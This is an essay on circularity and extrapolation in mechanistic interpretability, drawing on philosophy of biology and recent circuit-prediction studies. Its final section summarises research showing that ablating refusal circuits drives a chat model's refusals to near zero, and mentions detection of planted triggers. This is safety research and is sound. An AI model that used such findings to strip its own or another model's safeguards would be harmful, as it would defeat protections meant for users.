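Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) examines two strategies behind such discoveries. Decomposition separates a system's functions and parts, and localization assigns particular functions to particular parts. Both can fail because nature may not divide up the way researchers assume. Francken and colleagues cite them for the idea of reconstituting the phenomenon, in which scientists redefine what they are explaining after learning more about the mechanism. For example, a researcher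 trying to explain "refusal" in the chat model might find that apologies about locked files don't involve the harm part, and decide that "refusal" covers two phenomena.

Francken and colleagues describe such a loop in cognitive neuroscience, which they call the cycle of kinds. It starts with experimental tasks. In a stop-signal task, people press a key unless a stop signal appears. In a Simon task, they may have to press a key on the left in response to something on the right. Psychologists use both tasks to measure the ability to hold back a response, but the Simon task might instead measure how people choose between responses.

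Researchers who compare the brain mechanisms behind the two tasks end up back at the tasks, because they have to rely on their idea of the ability when deciding which differences between the mechanisms matter. Circuit researchers reason in a similar circle when they use transfer tests to decide whether two sets of prompts belong to one task, and use the task to decide which outputs a circuit must preserve.

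Francken and colleagues don't consider the cycle vicious, because researchers can repeat it with different tasks and improve on their earlier answers. They compare it to the study of temperature, which began with only the feeling of hotness.

They also admit that tasks, abilities and mechanisms might settle into a stable but shallow arrangement that only a revolution in the field could improve. "Adding without carries, by means of two column adders" is such an arrangement. The phenomenon and the mechanism match perfectly on the developer's original pairs, so she would have no reason to revise either until she looked beyond those pairs.

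### When is a circle harmless?

Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, sorts circles by their effects. He calls a circle vicious if it leads to a contradiction. Other circles lead to no contradiction but leave something undetermined. A third kind is benign because only one answer fits. His simplest example is a yin-yang symbol with a total area of 1, where

black area = white area

white area = 1 − black area

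Each area depends on the other, but the only solution is one half for both. If we knew that the areas were equal but not their total, they could have any value.

The circularity in the addition example leaves the answer undetermined in the same way. Two consistent pairings of phenomenon and mechanism fit all 3,025 results. One pairs correct addition with a mechanism that carries at 10, and the other pairs adding each column separately with a mechanism that never carries.

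The chemist John Dalton was in a similar position. He needed the formula of water to work out the relative weights of hydrogen and oxygen atoms, and he needed the weights to work out the formula. He chose HO, and he had no evidence that could show this was wrong. Chemists took more than half a century to establish that the formula is H₂O.

Norton adds that if no evidence could break a circle, scientists may treat the answer as a convention. This is reasonable for the word "refusal", which people can use to mean withholding help or apologizing. But how the chat model responds to a harmful request spread over several messages is not a convention.

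Radiocarbon dating shows how evidence can correct circular reasoning. The method estimates an object's age from how much of its carbon-14 has decayed, so researchers need to know how much it originally contained. They first assumed it had contained the same amount as similar things do today. When they tested the method on objects historians had already dated, the dates disagreed. They used the historical dates to build a calibration curve, and now each method can be used to check the other. They could discover the mistake because nobody had defined an object's age as whatever the carbon-14 measurement gave.

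Revising a phenomenon and a mechanism together is likewise informative only if some possible result would have forced a different outcome. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit, but this definition can fail that condition. If a researcher drops a prompt from the task whenever the circuit fails to transfer to it, no result can count against "same task, same circuit". She could protect a claim about the chat model the same way, by adding "except when the request is spread over several messages" after seeing the claim fail in that case.

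She would learn more by deciding in advance which behavior she is explaining, so that she can't rescue her claim by redescribing that behavior later. Suppose she has separated declining from apologizing, and says that declining depends on the harm part and the withholding part but not on the phrase part. If she is right, the model will still give no help with harmful requests after she removes the phrase part. She can test this on kinds of request that played no role in her decision to separate the two. If the model gives harmful instructions, she has to include the phrase part in the mechanism or abandon the separation.

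Even careful revision depends on which cases researchers have examined. For example, a calibration curve built from objects of known age cannot correct the estimated age of an object older than all of them.

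## Can sameness of mechanism be known before the behavior, and does it predict it?

Medical researchers can't feed people a suspected poison to find out whether it causes cancer, so they feed it to rats and argue that it acts by the same mechanism in people. But to establish that the mechanism is the same, they seem to need the very knowledge about people that they were trying to do without. The developer in the addition example has a similar problem with 47 + 38. Philosophers have proposed a solution for biology, and since 2025 several groups have measured how well shared mechanisms predict what neural networks do.

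### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott asks what justifies extrapolating to the target (the population we want to know about) if nobody has done the right experiments on it, and what use the animal study is if somebody has.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a schematic version. Suppose that X affects Y in one population by changing Z, and we want to know whether X also affects Y in a second. If we check that X changes Z and that Z changes Y in the second population, we know that X affects Y there without needing the first.

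The problem also affects social policy. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe a nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children under two. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families there often gave the extra food to other members of the household. The program taught mothers about nutrition, but they often didn't control what their children ate, because men did the shopping and a mother-in-law ran some households. Running the program in Bangladesh would have revealed all this, but too late to predict whether the program would work.

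This circle differs from the one that arises when "the addition mechanism" means whatever produces correct sums. The steps by which a rat's body processes a poison can be described without mentioning cancer, and a person's body could go through the same steps without developing a tumor. So the claim that people share the rat's mechanism isn't empty or true by definition, but it is hard to get evidence for it. A better definition would solve the developer's original problem, but she would still face the extrapolator's circle unless checking for the mechanism were easier than observing the behavior.

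### Comparing only the doubtful stages

Steel calls his solution comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter.

His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mold on food. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. The question was whether people respond to aflatoxin like rats or like mice.

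Rats first convert aflatoxin into a product that can damage DNA. A second step can make this product harmless, but in rats much of it survives and binds to DNA. The damaged cells then have unusually high rates of one particular mutation. Researchers also found this mutation in cancer-promoting genes of exposed rats, but not of unexposed ones.

Species often differ in how they process chemicals, so researchers compared the stages of that processing in mice, rats and people. The first stage was similar in all three. The second was extremely effective at making the poison harmless in mice, but not in rats or people. The same mutation also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that the rat was the better guide to people, although nobody had traced the whole process in a living person.

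Researchers can save more work by looking at a late stage. Khosrowi represents the aflatoxin mechanism as a chain:

exposure → X → A → Z → B → E → cancer

Suppose that people and rats are most likely to differ at stages Z and E. If every effect of the poison passes through E, researchers need to compare only E. If exposure changes E in people as it does in rats, any differences at earlier stages didn't prevent that change.

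This shortcut requires that no other path bypass E and that the earlier stages leave a distinctive mark on E. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, think researchers can rarely confirm these conditions.

Steel's formal result also supports only a modest conclusion. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that if the mechanism is intact in at least some people and its different routes don't work against each other, researchers can infer that a substance promotes cancer in people, but not how large the effect is. Russo adds that several mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so learning that the effect occurs in people doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. A result this weak would not help the developer. She needs to know that the answer is 85, not just that larger digits tend to produce larger answers.

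### Does the circle return?

Howick and colleagues argue that Steel doesn't escape the circle. Scientists had to study people as well as rodents to show that the first and second rounds of processing were similar across species. Once they had the human studies, according to Howick and colleagues, the rodent studies were redundant.

This goes too far, because the animal study would be redundant only if the stages examined in people were enough to settle the outcome. The human studies covered some stages of the process but didn't follow it from exposure to tumor. The evidence connecting the DNA damage to cancer came from the rats. Howick and colleagues complain that one of the human studies used only blood samples in a laboratory and no clinical outcomes, but that is why the rats were still useful.

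Their other objections are stronger. One is that researchers often miss part of a mechanism. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent deaths after heart attacks. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5 percent of those taking one of two such drugs died of cardiac arrest or an abnormal heart rhythm, compared with 1.2 percent of those taking a placebo. The drugs had activated another mechanism that nobody suspected. A bottleneck doesn't protect against this, because the unknown mechanism may bypass it.

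A mechanism may also behave differently outside the laboratory. St. John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases the activity of enzymes that help break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. Yet a clinical study found no reduction in patients' levels of certain steroids, presumably because something else in the body compensated. Some drugs can also have opposite effects in different people, as when drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures.

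Pérez-González and Iranzo think these objections mostly affect the use of mechanisms to justify an extrapolation by similarity, which requires researchers to compare all or most of the stages that might differ. Researchers can block an extrapolation by finding just one relevant difference, even with a very incomplete picture of the mechanism. Someone who knew who buys the food in rural Bangladesh would have had good reason not to rely on the results from Tamil Nadu. But she couldn't have inferred that the program would fail in Bangladesh, since it might have worked there in some other way.

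Howick and colleagues accept that knowledge of mechanisms sometimes justifies extrapolation. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one. A brain scan shows which kind of stroke a patient has had, so the doctor can identify the mechanism before giving the drug and seeing its effect. The developer would like to do the same with her network.

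Khosrowi objects that in the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some already had cancer, so the question was what had caused it. He calls this attributive extrapolation, but policymakers usually need predictive extrapolation, because they want to know what will happen if they do something for the first time.

His example is a plan to hand out insecticide-treated bed nets in a place that has never had any. The nets reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Statistics about the new place can't show how its residents will use the nets, because nobody there owns one. Handing some out would show how residents use them, but that would mean carrying out the plan.

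Khosrowi still considers comparative process tracing promising. He thinks researchers can avoid the circle by testing parts of the mechanism separately and using other kinds of evidence. For example, they could expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask residents what they would do with a net. The answers may be unreliable, but they are evidence about one stage of the mechanism that researchers can gather without knowing the effect on malaria rates.

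### What changes with a neural network

A developer has far better access to her network than a biologist has to a patient. She can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and change one part at a time. The parameters and connections are the same for every input, so unlike Khosrowi's policymakers, she doesn't have to worry that the new case has a different causal structure. But she can get the activations for an input only by running the network on it, and a complete run also reveals the output.

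Internal evidence can still be useful when a researcher can see a model's output but can't tell whether it is right. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) study this situation in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their five tasks, a model has to say whether an item's price falls between two limits. Earlier work had found where the model represents the comparisons this requires. Huang and colleagues change an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which makes the model less accurate.

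To predict whether the model's answer to one of these altered prompts is correct, they copy its internal representation of the comparison from that prompt into its runs on familiar prompts. If the model then gives the same answer as it gave to the altered prompt, that answer probably came from the comparison rather than a quirk of the wording, so they predict that it is correct. They score a method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On altered prompts, their method improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or internal features chosen without regard to their causal role.

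Internal evidence can also help a researcher generalize from a sample of inputs. Suppose the developer runs 100 randomly chosen sums that need a carry, and the network gets them all right. From the outputs alone, she can be about 95 percent confident that it gets fewer than 3 percent of such sums wrong. If she also finds that each column's result depends only on its own digits and the incoming carry, she can extend her conclusion to combinations of digits that her sample missed. The activations might also show that some correct answers were nearly wrong. If any signal above 0.5 counts as a carry, a signal of 0.51 leads to the same correct answer as one of 0.99 but is much less reassuring.

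Predicting a model's behavior without running any new inputs avoids the circularity most completely. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* did this with 270 small transformers that judge strings of parentheses. The training strings fit two rules equally well. A model could check that a string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones, or that they are properly nested. The string "())(" passes only the first check, and no string like it appeared in training.

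The researchers ran the models on familiar strings and looked for attention heads that distinguish the points where more parentheses have closed than opened. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. The researchers could make this prediction from the familiar strings and needed the new ones only to check it.

However, the heads that predicted the nesting rule did not always help carry it out. When the researchers ablated them, they found that some had been suppressing the rule. The heads still indicated what the model had learned, so a successful prediction from a network's internals is not necessarily evidence that the same mechanism is at work.

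The same experiments contain a real case of a part that seems irrelevant on familiar inputs but matters on new ones. Some single-layer models classified the new strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have used this rule on the familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. The researchers suspect that a circuit left over from early training was suppressed on familiar strings but determined the output on new ones.

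### Arithmetic in digits and in words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested whether a shared circuit predicts success when the same problem appears in a different form. They gave 13 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each problem appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals".

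They compared each model's runs on a problem and on its reverse, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the problem over its answer to the reverse. They didn't need an answer key because they used the model's own answers, right or wrong. The 1 percent of neurons that contributed most on problems in digits made up the model's numeric circuit. For each problem in words, they added up the contributions of the neurons in that circuit to measure how strongly the model engaged it.

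| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Models in which engagement predicted correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 12 of 13 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 11 of 13 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 9 of 13 |

Median accuracy on problems in digits was 87.4 percent. The overlap is the number of neurons the two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

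Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeric circuit were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though with only 13 models the Italian result could be due to chance. For individual problems, the typical correlation between engaging the circuit and answering correctly was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian, counting only the models where it was statistically significant.

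When a model barely engaged its numeric circuit, it almost never got the answer right. When it engaged the circuit strongly, it was more likely to succeed but still often failed. The circuit may work correctly while the model misreads a number word or makes a mistake writing the answer.

These results depend on an approximation, so de Varda and colleagues also copied activations directly from one run to another. The numeric circuit's effect correlated positively with accuracy in 35 of 38 model-language combinations, and this correlation was much stronger than the one for randomly chosen neurons.

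They compared engagement with simpler predictors in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Engagement did at least as well as two classifiers trained to predict correctness from the model's activations. The best single predictor was entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. In English, engagement accounted for 11.0 percent of the variation in correctness and entropy for 11.9 percent. In Spanish the figures were 5.3 and 20.4 percent, and in Italian 6.0 and 11.1 percent. Engagement still added information that the other predictors lacked.

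The method can't give the answer in advance because it needs the model's answers to both versions of each problem. It predicts whether an answer is correct, as Huang and colleagues do, not what the answer will be.

### Circuits across styles of image

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, predict how well a whole model will do on a new kind of data. They trained 48 image classifiers, with various architectures and training methods, to recognize seven kinds of object in PACS, a standard dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each classifier on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth.

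For each kind of object, the researchers extracted a circuit in every training style and measured how similar the circuits were on a scale from 0 to 1. Their Circuit Alignment Score is

average similarity for the same kind of object − average similarity for different kinds

Suppose a classifier's circuit for dogs in photos has a similarity of 0.8 to its circuit for dogs in paintings, but only 0.3 to its circuit for horses in paintings. If the other objects follow the same pattern, its score is the difference, 0.5. A classifier with a high score recognizes dogs in much the same way in every training style, and differently from horses.

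The table shows how closely each predictor's ranking of the classifiers matched their ranking by accuracy in the new style. A perfect match is 1.

| Predictor | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | Circuits in the training styles | 0.88 |
| Ordinary test accuracy | Labeled images in the training styles | 0.73 |
| ALine-D | Agreement between models on images in the new style | 0.72 |
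| CKA | Similarity of activations | 0.58 |
| SVCCA | Similarity of activations | 0.23 |

The comparison with ordinary test accuracy suggests that the circuits contain information that test results don't, which is the most important point for the same-mechanism argument. The score also worked among classifiers with the same architecture, so differences between architectures don't fully explain its success. On two larger datasets, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79. Another circuit-based method reached 0.98 on PACS with one architecture, but it needs data from new styles to calibrate its predictions.

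Unlike engagement with the numeric circuit, the Circuit Alignment Score can be computed without running the new inputs. It avoids the circularity by predicting something less specific, how models rank rather than which images they will get wrong. The highest-ranked configuration was 89.4 percent accurate in new styles, so it still misclassified about one image in ten.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the score will put two models in the wrong order. If M is the number of styles sampled, m is the average difference between the two models' scores, and σ² is how much that difference varies from style to style, the chance of a wrong order is at most

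σ² / (M × m²)

With three styles and a difference that varies by about as much as its average, the limit is one third. But "the wrong order" means wrong relative to the scores the models would get if researchers could sample every style. Banerjee and colleagues can draw conclusions about accuracy only by assuming that more accurate models have higher scores. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

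They prove that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every style must have circuits that stay similar across styles and distinct between objects. A safety argument would require the converse, that a classifier with such circuits will be accurate.

### Stability across parts of a task

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks whether a model uses the same circuit for different parts of one task. He gives every edge e in the model's computation graph a score,

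c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

where L measures performance. He then checks whether two subtasks rank the edges in the same order of importance. A model is stable to the extent that its rankings agree across subtasks.

Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, the circuits for these subtasks fell into about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. The model's accuracy also depended on the order, and for some pairs of lengths, swapping the numbers changed it by more than 20 percent.

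In a second experiment, the model phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding parentheses can't change the result. But phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without parentheses, and adding them reduced its performance by 40 percent. Parentheses can matter when an expression also contains "and". For example, "(not True) and False" is false, but "not (True and False)" is true. The model also used different circuits for these expressions with and without parentheses, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

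Different circuits were therefore a bad sign for one kind of expression and a good sign for the other. Sun can justify this difference from the rules of logic, but a researcher who interpreted the circuits only after seeing the accuracy could explain almost any result. His main experiments also compare patterns of circuits with patterns of accuracy without measuring how closely the two match or testing a rival predictor based on the model's outputs, so they are weaker evidence than the other two studies.

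### Why the correlations are not empty

If "the same mechanism" meant "whatever produces the right answer", it would predict correct answers by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The measures in these studies could have failed to predict correct answers, and sometimes they did. Engagement with the numeric circuit wasn't a reliable predictor in every model or language.

De Varda and colleagues also built a version of the circuit from problems written in digits that Llama-3.1-8B had answered incorrectly. Engagement of this circuit barely predicted success in other formats. The correlations were −0.05 in English, 0.11 in Spanish and 0.10 in Italian, compared with 0.38, 0.30 and 0.38 for a circuit built from correct answers. The researchers needed the model's behavior to choose a useful circuit, but using it didn't guarantee that the circuit would predict anything about problems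 written in words.

This answers the charge of emptiness for these measures, but it doesn't show that they measure sameness of mechanism in any deeper sense. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell whether two formats use the same neurons, but not whether those neurons perform the same computation. A method that only counted shared parts couldn't distinguish network A from network C, because the two differ only in their threshold for carrying.

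### Predicting failure and predicting success

The arithmetic results are more useful for predicting failure than success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model engages its circuit on 400 of 1,000 problems. It gets 250 of those right, but only 5 of the other 600. The model is then wrong on about 99 percent of the problems where it doesn't engage the circuit, but right on only about 63 percent of those where it does.

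Some of this difference comes from the difficulty of the task. A typical model in the study got about 93 percent of the Italian problems wrong, so anyone could predict failure fairly reliably without looking at a circuit. The English results are more informative because the models succeeded more often.

A safety argument usually has to predict success, because it infers good behavior from the mechanism being active. In the arithmetic study, a model could engage the right circuit and still get the answer wrong. Failure to engage the circuit would be more useful, as a warning to developers about which outputs to distrust.

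The asymmetry is more helpful to someone who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model can't perform a task without a certain circuit, and nothing engages that circuit, the model will fail at the task. But she would have to rule out other ways of performing it, and she might overlook one, as the doctors who prescribed the heart drugs did.

### Does any of this apply to safety?

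Accuracy at arithmetic and image recognition is only indirectly relevant to safety. One of Huang and colleagues' tasks involves unlearning, training meant to make a model suppress something it knows, but they still predict whether the model's answers are correct. Keenan and colleagues' method for detecting planted triggers addresses a safety problem, though they tested it on image classifiers.

Research on refusals is closer to what a chat model developer would need. *SafeEvo* (2026) extracted refusal circuits that contained less than 1 percent of a model's parameters. Each circuit, when run alone, refused every harmful request in a different set from the one used to find it. Removing the circuits from the full models reduced refusals to between 0 and 0.63 percent.

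The circuits therefore transferred to new harmful requests, but this doesn't test whether their activity predicts what the full model will do on a particular request, because a circuit that refused everything would also refuse every harmful request. To test that, researchers would need to use requests that the full model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and check whether the circuit behaves differently in the two cases.

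*C-ΔΘ* (2026) gives some reason to expect transfer between subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits for refusing five categories of harmful request shared most of their components, so the model seems to rely largely on one mechanism for all five.

But a circuit found by studying refusals may not be what determines whether the model refuses. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) used 16 harmful prompts to find 50 neurons associated with refusal in the model Qwen3-4B. Ablating them changed the format of the response on 80 percent of 520 harmful prompts, yet the model almost never complied. The neurons controlled which standard refusal the model used. Their activity on a new request might help predict how the model would word a refusal, but it would be poor evidence that the model would refuse.
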